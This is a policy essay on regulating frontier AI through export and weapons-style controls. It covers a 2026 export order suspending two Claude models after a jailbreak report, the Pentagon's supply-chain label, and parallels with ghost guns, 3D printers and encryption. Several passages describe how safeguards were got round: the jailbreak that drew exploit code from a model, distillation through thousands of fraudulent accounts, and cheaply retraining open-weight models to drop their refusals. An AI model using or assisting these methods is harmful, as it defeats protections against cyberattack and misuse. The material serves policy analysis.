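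There is no good official answer yet on whether the chip controls work. In April 2026, when the controls were three and a half years old, a House committee approved a bill that would order the State Department's intelligence bureau to report on the question, according to AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026* (2026). Congressional auditors had complained about much the same lack of evidence for the older limits on computer exports.

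Prices are a good first measure of whether the chip controls are working. Smuggled chips have sometimes sold for 1.5 to 2 times their normal price, according to Epoch AI. As long as Chinese buyers pay that much extra, the controls are keeping chips scarce. If the premium disappeared while the controls stayed in force, either smuggling would have become easy or Chinese chips would have become good enough to replace the smuggled ones.

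The H200 decision could provide a better test of whether the controls were the main obstacle. If they were, Chinese developers that receive large numbers of H200s should catch up noticeably more within a year or so than those that don't. Chips were probably not what held them back if both groups' models improve at about the same rate. Researchers would need to know which companies had the chips and how they used them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses its computing power without checks on customers.

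It is harder to tell whether the controls created China's chip industry or only sped it up. China announced in 2014 that it wanted to lead the world in chips by 2030, so some of the growth since 2022 would have happened anyway. One could compare China's production of the advanced chips that the controls cover with its production of the older types it was free to buy. Much faster growth in the restricted types would suggest that the controls were responsible, although China also directs its subsidies towards whatever the United States restricts.

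Sales after a control is lifted are also useful evidence, but they are easy to misread. When the United States allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted imports of the chip. A fall in Nvidia's sales after that is therefore weak evidence of whether Chinese companies prefer Huawei's chips. It does suggest that the control's effect on Chinese policy may outlast the control, and that Washington can't undo that effect simply by offering to sell again.

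## The June 2026 export order on two Claude models, and limits on official power

The chip controls cover the machines that run AI models, but not the models themselves. For eighteen days in June 2026, however, the American government applied export law to two Claude models that customers were already using. This was the first time it had used export controls to cut off access to an AI model.

### Release, recall and return

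Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for defending software against attack. Anthropic says Mythos can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts.

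Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. They got Fable to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. The government learned of their report, and at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, saying it needed a licence before any foreign person could use either model. The requirement also covered foreigners in the United States who weren't permanent residents, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it shut both models off for everyone.

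The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. David Sacks, giving the government's version, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, that the company refused, and that the jailbreak allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the concern, and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially meant asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws.

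Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tried could write the same attack demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small, cheap models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but other researchers with the Amazon report could check it. If the result is right, stopping Fable did little to hinder hackers, who could have used other models.

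Officials might still have had reason to worry, because a harmless demonstration can reveal a weakness that somebody later uses for something worse. Anthropic answers that it deliberately blocks many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that the jailbreak unlocked only requests within that margin. It had found no universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, but it expected that somebody eventually would.

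On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos, but only for listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list covered more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable came back the next day.

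By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company had promised the government earlier access to new models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for official tests. According to DW, Lutnick cited Anthropic's agreement to detect and address security risks in his letter. Since he had published no conditions for lifting the order, outsiders can't tell which of these concessions he required.

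### The powers Lutnick cited

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that a particular export now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific customers, often before it publishes a broader rule. No previously known letter had covered all foreigners worldwide.

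Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is an export regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm thinks the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern some factual basis. But Lutnick applied the rule to every foreign person, which would include, for example, a nurse in Norway. The risk that a Chinese officer might pose as that nurse is a weak reason to cover all foreigners, because the officer could also pose as an American.

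The other ground is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. This section fits frontier AI better, but the Act requires an interagency and public notice process. Four members of Congress (2026), two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions, including whether his department had followed that process, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the order lifted.

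Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, but "is informed" letters don't need their approval. That describes how BIS normally handles the letters, but it doesn't settle whether the Commerce Department could skip the 2018 Act's procedure when it relied on that Act.

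After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, Kessler also denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When a member asked whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing body. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with an emergency, though CAISI may have reached it only after the order.

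### Is answering a prompt an export?

None of these powers would matter unless Anthropic was exporting something. Suppose that an engineer in Toronto asks Fable to find a fault in a payroll program. Her request travels to a data centre in the United States, the model runs there, and a page of text and code travels back. Rozenshtein considers three things that the law might treat as the export:

| Possible export | Does the engineer get it? | Whom a control would affect |
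|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | No | Anthropic's foreign employees who work with the weights |
| The answer | Yes | Foreign users whose answers contain controlled information |
| The use of the model | Yes | All foreign users |

The weights are the easiest to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. They never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them wouldn't affect the engineer, but it would affect the company's foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the jailbreak.

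An answer might count as an export if it contains information that somebody needs to make or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Her payroll advice wouldn't qualify. Officials would also have to say which controlled item an answer helps with, but Lutnick's letter named the two models without specifying a controlled item or a kind of answer.

That leaves the use of the model. Lutnick's order reached ordinary customers by treating that use as an export. But in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had treated the use of software over the internet as a service, not an export, as long as the provider didn't hand over the underlying technology or source code. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website when Lutnick sent his letter.

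The law on deemed exports, which would apply if the engineer were a Canadian visiting Ohio, has a similar limit. The provider has to "release" technology or source code to the foreign person. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. A visitor who looks through a night-vision sight doesn't learn how to make one, but he might if he reads the drawings. Someone who uses Fable sees neither its source code nor its weights.

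The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training on enough of its answers, a method called distillation, so each answer transfers a little of the technology. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. Programmers can sometimes work out a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the deemed-export rule still excludes that version, so the mere possibility of copying a model from its answers shouldn't count as a release either.

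That comparison may understate the danger, because distillation seems much more practical than reconstructing source code. But the argument would justify limiting customers who send huge numbers of questions, not banning one engineer with a payroll problem. It also has little to do with the Amazon report, which was about hacking. So Commerce would have had a strong case for controlling the weights, but probably a weak one for controlling every foreigner's access.

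Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, sees a more basic mismatch. Export law assumes that an item moves from one country to another, but a closed model stays where it is while foreigners use it. To control that use, a government would need a law that explicitly covers it. It could reasonably want one, just as it might want to stop a foreign army from hiring American engineers to answer questions by phone.

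### The lawsuit, the bill and the later rule

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product around Fable. It sued the government on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, The Next Web (2026) reports. Legion claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the order went beyond what the export statutes allow. According to Thubron, in *A legal tech startup is suing the US government*, it also said that every day without Fable made it less likely to survive.

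Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, and Legion dropped the case, so *Legion LegalTech v. United States* produced no ruling on whether remote access is an export. Diana Shutzer, one of the company's lawyers, said the case had been about "whether a federal agency can shut off commercial AI infrastructure without warning", in remarks her firm, Spencer Fane, published in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

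Other challengers would face similar problems. An order can do most of its damage in three weeks, and few courts decide a hard question that quickly. Congress also exempted export control decisions from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies. A company therefore has to show that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution, not just that they judged the evidence badly. Anthropic complied and negotiated, even though it had more to lose than anyone.

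Congress could settle part of the question with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items. Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they can't buy. The House passed the bill by 369 to 22 on 12 January, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and it then went to the Senate Banking Committee. In late June, FDD Action was still urging Congress to pass it in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless the Senate acts first.

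Five months before the order, the bill's sponsor, Michael Lawler, undermined Lutnick's legal position by saying that under current law "physical export controls do not apply to remote access of items" (Lawler, 2026, *Lawler’s Remote Access Security Act Passes House*). His statement isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power that officials already have. Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to show that a model is a controlled item before controlling access to it.

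The November rule on rented chips, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), left the question open. Its licence requirement applies to the export of the chip, so BIS didn't have to claim that renting out a computer is an export. It also abolished the control-list category for model weights. By December BIS had not restored the category or given up the theory behind the June letter.

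Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly approach, in which BIS could use its temporary category for newly controlled items to publish the technical features of the models that worry it. Every developer would then know whether its next model needed a licence. Kessler seems content to leave developers less certain. He told the House that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the June executive order, under which they voluntarily show their models to the government before release.

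### On or off

The June order worked quickly because the weights were on servers that Anthropic controlled and because the company obeyed. No government could recall a rifle from millions of owners in one evening. A regulator with a sound legal basis could use the same method against a closed model that turned out to be dangerous, which is an advantage over most weapons law.

But the order was an odd way to stop hackers. It didn't bar Americans from using the jailbreak, so an American criminal lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell him apart from a foreigner. It also let Anthropic's American staff keep using the models inside the company, so it would have done little about an agent that escaped from there.

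A gun dealer checks the identification of one customer at a time, while Anthropic would have had to check what it described as hundreds of millions of people. It could start requiring passports, but users would lose a good deal of privacy, and criminals could buy or steal verified accounts. Mythos came back five days before Fable despite having fewer safeguards, largely because its users were organisations that officials could list. Licensing access seems feasible for a few hundred known institutions but very difficult for a mass market.

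Separating dangerous uses from harmless ones was no easier. The request in the Amazon report was to read some code and fix its flaws, which people who defend computer systems ask for every day. If Lutnick had ordered Anthropic to block that kind of request within a week, he would have got roughly the result he accepted on 30 June, and most customers would have kept their access. Instead, he first forbade nearly everything, then negotiated exceptions.

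Axios reports that the order also weakened the cyber defences of American allies, which lost the models, and European officials told Semafor that they were frustrated to depend on decisions in Washington. Foreign companies that lost access to Fable overnight now have a reason to find another supplier, as some governments did when the United States wouldn't sell them large drones.

Anthropic's treatment also looked selective. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. OpenAI did face some limits. On the day Mythos partly returned, it released GPT-5.6, at first only to partners the government had approved, but the government had requested this restriction rather than ordered it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that officials increasingly make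 major policy through private letters to single companies, without open rules that apply to everyone.

### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

People quickly suspected favouritism because Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Pentagon. The company had loosened its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports, from the court's opinion, that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded on 24 February that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

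On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant risk to the Pentagon's supply chain. Anthropic learned of this by email the next day. Two days later the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Contractors also had to keep Claude out of their work for the Pentagon. Croxton (2026) points out in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that officials usually reserve this label for companies they suspect of ties to hostile governments.

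The Pentagon had used two separate legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite results. In August, a federal judge in California ruled that one designation was "illegal and baseless" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found no credible threat and held that the Pentagon had retaliated against the company for publicly criticising the government's position.

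On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchasing. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing authorised work (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The ruling let the Pentagon continue removing Claude and barring it from defence work.

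On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that Hegseth failed to provide the notice and chance to respond that Congress had required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

The Pentagon had a legitimate worry. An army can't safely depend on software that its supplier may switch off during a war, just as it wouldn't buy tanks whose maker could lock the guns. Dwarkesh Patel, who is very critical of the designation, says he would probably have turned down Anthropic's contract himself. He objects that Hegseth went beyond buying from someone else and made other contractors keep Claude out of their Pentagon work, which put pressure on the rest of Anthropic's business. That pressure would grow as AI became part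 of everything the contractors made.

When Lutnick's export order came out, Hegseth celebrated it as proof that he had been right to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. This doesn't show that the order was retaliation, since another department issued it after a real report from one of Anthropic's own investors and lifted it within three weeks. But cabinet members shouldn't gloat over emergency orders if the government wants people to believe those orders are about safety.

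### Vague terms and political pressure

Patel argues more broadly that AI safety laws would make this kind of coercion easier. He lists terms that such laws might use, including "catastrophic risk", "threats to national security" and "autonomy risk", and imagines how a hostile government could apply them. Officials could call a model manipulative and ban it for telling users that the president's tariffs are a mistake. They could call a model a security threat if it refuses to help with mass surveillance, or an autonomy risk if its developer trained it to refuse illegal military orders.

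Patel has a good historical example in the Patriot Act of 2001, which let the government collect records "relevant" to an investigation. Officials decided that nearly every American's phone records were relevant, because some of them might be useful one day, and secret courts approved the programme for years. The Pentagon's threats against Anthropic also relied on laws written for other purposes. The supply-chain power was meant to keep parts from companies like Huawei out of military equipment. The Defense Production Act, which officials also threatened to use, dates from 1950 and the Korean War. Patel asks why, if officials can stretch these laws so far, anyone should give them one aimed directly at AI.

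One answer is that officials did all this without an AI law, and refusing to pass one wouldn't take away their export letters or purchasing bans. Patel himself mentions other ways the government could already punish an AI company, such as refusing permits for its power plants, opening an antitrust case, or pressuring partners that want federal contracts.

The terms also don't have to be as vague as he fears. California's SB 53 counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could pass a fixed threshold for casualties or damage, and an official would struggle to classify an opinion about tariffs that way. The word "could" still leaves room for abuse, because somebody has to predict what a model might do. A law that let officials act only after a bad result on a published test would leave less room.

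"National security" is harder to define, and the events of 2026 support Patel most strongly on this term. Lutnick and Hegseth both relied on it. A court accepted it in one case, but in another a judge refused to treat it as a "blank check", the phrase in Law360's headline *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. If Congress writes an AI law that lets officials block any model that threatens national security, without defining such a threat, Patel's warning will probably come true.

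Patel admits he doesn't know how to design a regulator that officials wouldn't be tempted to abuse. He also grants that regulation could help competing companies slow down together. So his argument is a strong reason to limit a regulator's powers, but a weaker reason to have no regulator.

### What a statute could require

Rozenshtein argues that if the government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set standards and a procedure for doing so. Days before the June order, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, along with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Kessler told the House that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

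Critics worry that formal procedures take too long in an emergency. American aviation law avoids this by letting officials act first and requiring them to justify themselves within about a week. The Federal Aviation Administration can ground an airline immediately if it finds an emergency. The airline then has 48 hours to ask a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, to review that finding. The board must decide within five days and finish the whole appeal within 60.

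An AI statute could work in much the same way. The time limits on the right of this table are only illustrations:

| | The June 2026 order | A possible statute |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds | Military-intelligence risk, without details | A named dangerous ability, shown by a published test |
| Rival models | No public comparison | The same test for similar models |
| The company's reply | Private talks and no hearing | A written reply within three days |
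| Review | None before the order ended | An independent board decides within ten days |
| Duration | No limit | The order lapses after 14 days unless a judge extends it |
| Customers | No notice | Public reasons, with secrets removed, and a right to appeal |

Under this timetable, the 12 June order would have lapsed on 26 June, only four days before Lutnick withdrew it. The main gain would have been a public explanation and a decision by someone outside the Commerce Department. Legion might also have got an answer to its question.

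The review board would need a way to judge how severe a jailbreak is. Aviation inspectors have detailed standards for aircraft, but the AI industry has no agreed scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score close to zero on the first measure, because much weaker models could do the same things. Such a scale would be useful, but companies shouldn't have the final say on a test that determines when the government may stop them.

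A clear statute wouldn't keep politics out entirely. Revocations of gun licences fell by more than two-thirds after a change of president, under the same legal standard, though dealers had a right to notice and a hearing under both administrations. In the supply-chain case, Anthropic argues in its petition that Hegseth ignored a requirement from Congress to give notice and a chance to respond. Two of the three judges still ruled for him. Procedural rights protect people much less when courts defer to officials whenever they cite national security.

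A new law could also make matters worse if officials kept all their old powers. They could use the statute when they had good evidence and fall back on a private export letter when they didn't. Congress would need to make the new procedure the only way to block the release or use of a model, and bar officials from using "is informed" letters to do so. It could still let BIS control the weights themselves, where export law fits fairly well. Officials would probably resist losing the letters, which are convenient for them because they involve no deadline or published standard.

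## Copies, theft and home-made versions

The June order on Fable and Mythos worked because Anthropic controlled the servers that ran the models. A licensing system is much weaker once people can make or copy the controlled item outside the licensed factory. This happened first with encryption software and later with guns.

### Guns without a gun maker

Federal law has long let Americans who may own a gun make one for themselves without a licence or a serial number. Companies built a business on this by selling kits with a nearly finished frame and the other parts. Because the frame was unfinished, many sellers treated the kit as parts rather than a gun and skipped the background check. People call the finished guns "ghost guns" because they have no serial number for police to trace.

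The Justice Department counted 92,702 suspected home-made guns that police recovered between 2017 and 2023, and linked them to nearly 1,700 homicides. ATF publishes the total number of guns that police asked it to trace, which gives the home-made share:

| | 2017 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected home-made guns | 1,629 | 27,490 |
| All guns sent for tracing | 337,903 | 515,121 |
| Home-made share | 0.5% | 5.3% |

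Some of this growth is probably due to police learning to recognise and report the guns. ATF warns in *Protecting America from Trafficked Firearms* that traced guns are not a random sample. But the report found that home-made guns, which traffickers once considered an unreliable source, had become one of their ten main channels.

In 2022 ATF ruled that a gun-parts kit is a firearm if the buyer can readily turn it into a working gun. Sellers then needed a licence, serial numbers and background checks. The Supreme Court upheld the rule 7–2 in March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*. Justice Neil Gorsuch noted that a first-time user of one popular kit had built a gun from it in 21 minutes. According to the ABA Journal, he wrote that the law covers "some" kits. The Network for Public Health Law's *Bondi v. VanDerStok* explains that kits needing special tools or expertise may fall outside it. A seller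 could therefore try to escape the rule by making the kit slightly harder to finish, much as missile makers design to just below the range limit.

The rule seems to have helped. Recoveries grew by less than 1% in 2023, the smallest increase in seven years, according to The Trace (2025). In California, which had passed its own laws, they fell by more than 23% between 2021 and 2023, much faster than recoveries of other crime guns (The Trace, 2024). But Chicago police still found about 400 a year after Illinois passed a similar law. At least four of the twelve online retailers that The Trace checked were still selling kits.

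The rule had little effect on people who print their own parts, because no seller is involved. WYSU's *Thousands of guns are found at crime scenes* (2025) reports figures from Everytown, a gun-control group, showing that police in 20 cities recovered 32 printed guns in 2020 and 325 in 2024. Printed guns are still a small share of crime guns, but their number is growing fastest where gun laws are strictest, which suggests that some people turn to printing when they lose other sources.

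The kit rule is also in doubt again. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas held that it violates the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms, because Americans have made guns at home since colonial times (Law360's *ATF's Ghost Gun Rule Found Unconstitutional By Texas Judge*). The judge's injunction protects the gun-file company Defense Distributed and members of the Second Amendment Foundation, including future ones, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026).

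### Teaching a printer to refuse

Two states have now moved to regulate the machines that can make guns, as well as the guns themselves. New York's law, which Governor Hochul signed in May 2026, will require new 3D printers to compare designs with a library of gun parts and block any that are too similar. Lieb (2026) reports in *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* that the requirement won't start until 2029, or later if an expert panel finds that the technology isn't ready.

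California's law, AB 2047, is weaker because it depends on a technical standard that ASTM International, a private standards body, has not written. Governor Newsom signed the law on 26 September. According to the bill text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), the state's justice department must start checking for a standard by July 2027. If it finds a suitable one, it has two years to issue rules, and the ban on selling printers that don't comply begins a year after that. The department can stop looking if ASTM hasn't published a standard by July 2029. A standard published just before that cutoff might not affect sales until the middle of 2032.

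CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026) shows that an earlier version of the bill had a fixed start date in December 2029 and made it a crime to disable the block on printing firearms in order to make guns. Legislators removed both provisions. Californians can also keep the printers they already have, according to Morales's *California bill requiring 3D printers to block firearm printing becomes law* (2026).

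Engineers disagree about whether a block could work. An employee of Physna, which sells software for comparing shapes, told Lieb that the method is mature and ready. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports both states' legislation but says "it's not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. A stricter filter would catch more altered designs, but it would also refuse harmless pipes and wall hooks. *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement* (Stevenson, 2026) gives the example of a hand drill model, which looks rather like a pistol. If the printer accepts the drill, gun designers can make their parts look like drills.

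A 3D printer is a closer parallel to general-purpose AI than a gun is. People use 3D printers to make toys, artificial limbs and aircraft parts, and the machine works the same way whatever the design is for. A regulator who wants to keep the machine on sale has to pick out the few dangerous requests, and any filter will miss some of those and block some harmless ones. Anthropic had this problem in June, when its new classifier stopped the Amazon jailbreak but also blocked harmless coding requests more often.

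How well an AI model's safeguards hold depends heavily on who runs it. The company running a closed model can check each request, change the filter overnight and turn away suspicious customers, as a print shop can. Someone running an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, just as the owner of a 3D printer can replace the software that blocks gun parts. AI is also harder to filter than a printer, because a printer needs a finished design, which software can compare with known gun parts, while an AI model can help to produce a design that isn't in any library.

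### When encryption was a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For most of the Cold War its main users were armies and spies, and the State Department kept encryption software on the United States Munitions List with tanks and missiles. Anyone exporting it needed an arms licence. By the early 1990s ordinary companies also wanted encryption for online banking and shopping.

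The rule was hard to apply to something people could write down. In 1994 the State Department let people export a textbook of encryption programs freely, but ruled that a floppy disk with the same programs was a munition. Supporters of PGP, a program for encrypting email, later printed its source code as books, shipped them to Europe and had volunteers scan them back into computers.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper explaining it. Officials told him he needed a licence, and in 1995 he sued. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other, and that the licensing rule was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning that it made people get permission before speaking. A panel of appeals judges agreed in 1999, but the appeals court withdrew that decision so that more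 judges could rehear the case. The government relaxed its rules before they did, so Bernstein's victory never became a binding precedent.

The government had other reasons to give way. Foreign companies already sold strong encryption, American ones were losing business, and online shops needed secure connections. President Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in 1996, and in January 2000 his administration freed most of it for export after a single review. A reader of *OSD 384*, from the gun-rights newsletter Open Source Defense, commented that supporters of encryption won mainly because nobody could stop it, rather than through legal argument. That seems roughly right, although losing in court probably also discouraged officials.

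The controls did lasting damage because companies built deliberately weak encryption for foreigners. A key of *n* bits has 2^*n* possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work of trying them all. For much of the 1990s, the strongest encryption that companies could easily export used 40-bit keys, while Americans could buy 128-bit encryption. Computers that test a million keys a second can try every 40-bit key in 13 days. Trying every 128-bit key would take them about 3×10^26 times as long. In 1995 a French researcher used idle computers to break a message from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

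Websites kept supporting the weak versions so that foreign customers could connect, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers discovered FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker trick a modern browser and a website into using an export-grade key. The attacker could then break the key in hours for about $100. Roughly a third of websites with trusted certificates were vulnerable, fifteen years after the export rule ended. Within a year, researchers found two more attacks on export-grade encryption, Logjam and DROWN.

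A government that puts a halting mechanism in every AI chip, as Plan A proposes, would run a similar risk. The mechanism could still be there for hackers to find long after the agreement behind it had ended.

People often cite the encryption controls as proof that AI controls will fail too. The comparison is good for published models, which can be copied as easily as PGP was. It is much less useful for training, because one student could write an encryption program and run it on a home computer, whereas training a frontier model still takes a huge data centre.

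### Gun files

In May 2013 Cody Wilson's company, Defense Distributed, posted the files for a printable plastic pistol. The State Department applied the same munitions rules to the files and made Wilson take them down within days, but by then people had downloaded the files more than 100,000 times.

Wilson sued, making a free-speech argument much like Bernstein's. In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let him publish, but a group of states persuaded a judge to block the settlement. Officials then moved most ordinary guns to the Commerce Department's list and kept a licence requirement for putting ready-to-print gun files on the open internet. An appeals court let these rules take effect in 2021. The courts never decided whether the files are protected speech, and copies kept circulating.

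New York now bans distributing the files, and bans having them with the intention of making guns without a manufacturer's licence, according to The Reload's *New York Bans Digital Gun Files* (2026). The intent requirement protects people who only want to look at a file, but it means police have to prove what somebody planned to do. These laws give prosecutors an extra charge once they have found a suspect, but can do little about copies that nobody finds.

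### Three ways to copy a model

An M1 Abrams tank weighs more than 60 tonnes, and a thief would need a factory, special armour and trained workers to copy one. An AI model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive. A connection of one gigabit per second can move it in about four and a half hours. The owner still has the original after the theft, so an inspector who counts the stock will find nothing missing.

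An AI model's abilities can spread by three main routes:

| Route | What the other party gets | Where a regulator can act |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | The whole model, legally | Before the developer publishes it |
| Theft | The whole model, without the filters around it | At the developer's security, before the theft |
| Distillation | An imitation, usually incomplete | At the accounts that collect the answers, and the chips that train the copy |

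Theft can start with hackers or with somebody who has legitimate access. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, and about a week later somebody posted them for anyone to download. Screening recipients is a weak defence because a single leak can make the weights available to everyone. If each of 1,000 approved recipients has a 0.1% chance of leaking the file, the chance that at least one does is 63%. By comparison, a gun dealer who misjudges one buyer in 1,000 arms one dangerous person.

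Distillation is slower, because the copier has to collect many answers and then pay to train on them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, about what a busy programmer might have. Each question may look ordinary by itself, and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of accounts. This could explain why a capable model would not detect the copying, though Open Source Defense mocks the idea of a model that is too clever to release freely but "too dumb to know that it's being distilled". Identity checks would make it more expensive to open so many accounts.

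Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) objects that Washington keeps confusing these routes. When the government turned to trade and sanctions powers in July, its complaint was about fraudulent access and smuggled chips, not about open weights as such. This is a good reason to target the fraud and smuggling directly, but it doesn't address the separate worry about what people can do with a very capable model that anyone can download.

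How soon that happens depends on how far open models lag behind closed ones. After the June order, Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that he expected open-weight models to match Fable and Mythos in 6 to 12 months if trends held. This is an informal guess, but it is consistent with Chan's estimate that Chinese models, which include most of the best open ones, are several months or more behind. Refusing to license a dangerous closed model would therefore delay access to similar capabilities by about a year at most, unless the law also covers open models.

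### Safeguards that the owner can remove

Developers protect a closed model in at least two ways. They train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they run separate classifiers on their servers. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the classifiers and reverse the refusal training with more training. In 2023, researchers at Palisade, an AI safety organisation, removed the refusals from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200, and the model kept its general abilities.

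The cost is low because training a model to refuse changes little of what it has learned. The developer has already paid for the knowledge, so the person who retrains the model only has to change which requests it answers. Similarly, the switch that makes a pistol automatic is a cheap part that depends on an expensive gun somebody else has made.

Developers can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start. In 2025 researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit laboratory, and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology before they trained a model. The model then resisted much of the later training meant to teach it the subject, but it could still use such information if somebody supplied it in the prompt. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because a model has to be able to identify flaws in software to repair them.

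A developer that finds a problem in an open model can publish a corrected version, but people who prefer the old one will keep it. Nobody could have switched off Fable in June if its weights had been on thousands of private computers. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) concludes that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export rules work only at the right chokepoints.

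Officials who test a model before an open release should test it with the refusals trained out, since some users will run it that way. They should also assume that users will find better tools for it over the following years, because the model can't be recalled once it is released.

### Plan A's ban

Plan A would stop companies in the United States and China from training new open-weight models after 2030. Governments would leave the existing ones alone, and nobody would search private computers for them. Alexander calls the ban a real loss of freedom, but he suspects it may make little difference. The latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and if a frontier model costs $10 billion in 2030, companies may not want to give one away.

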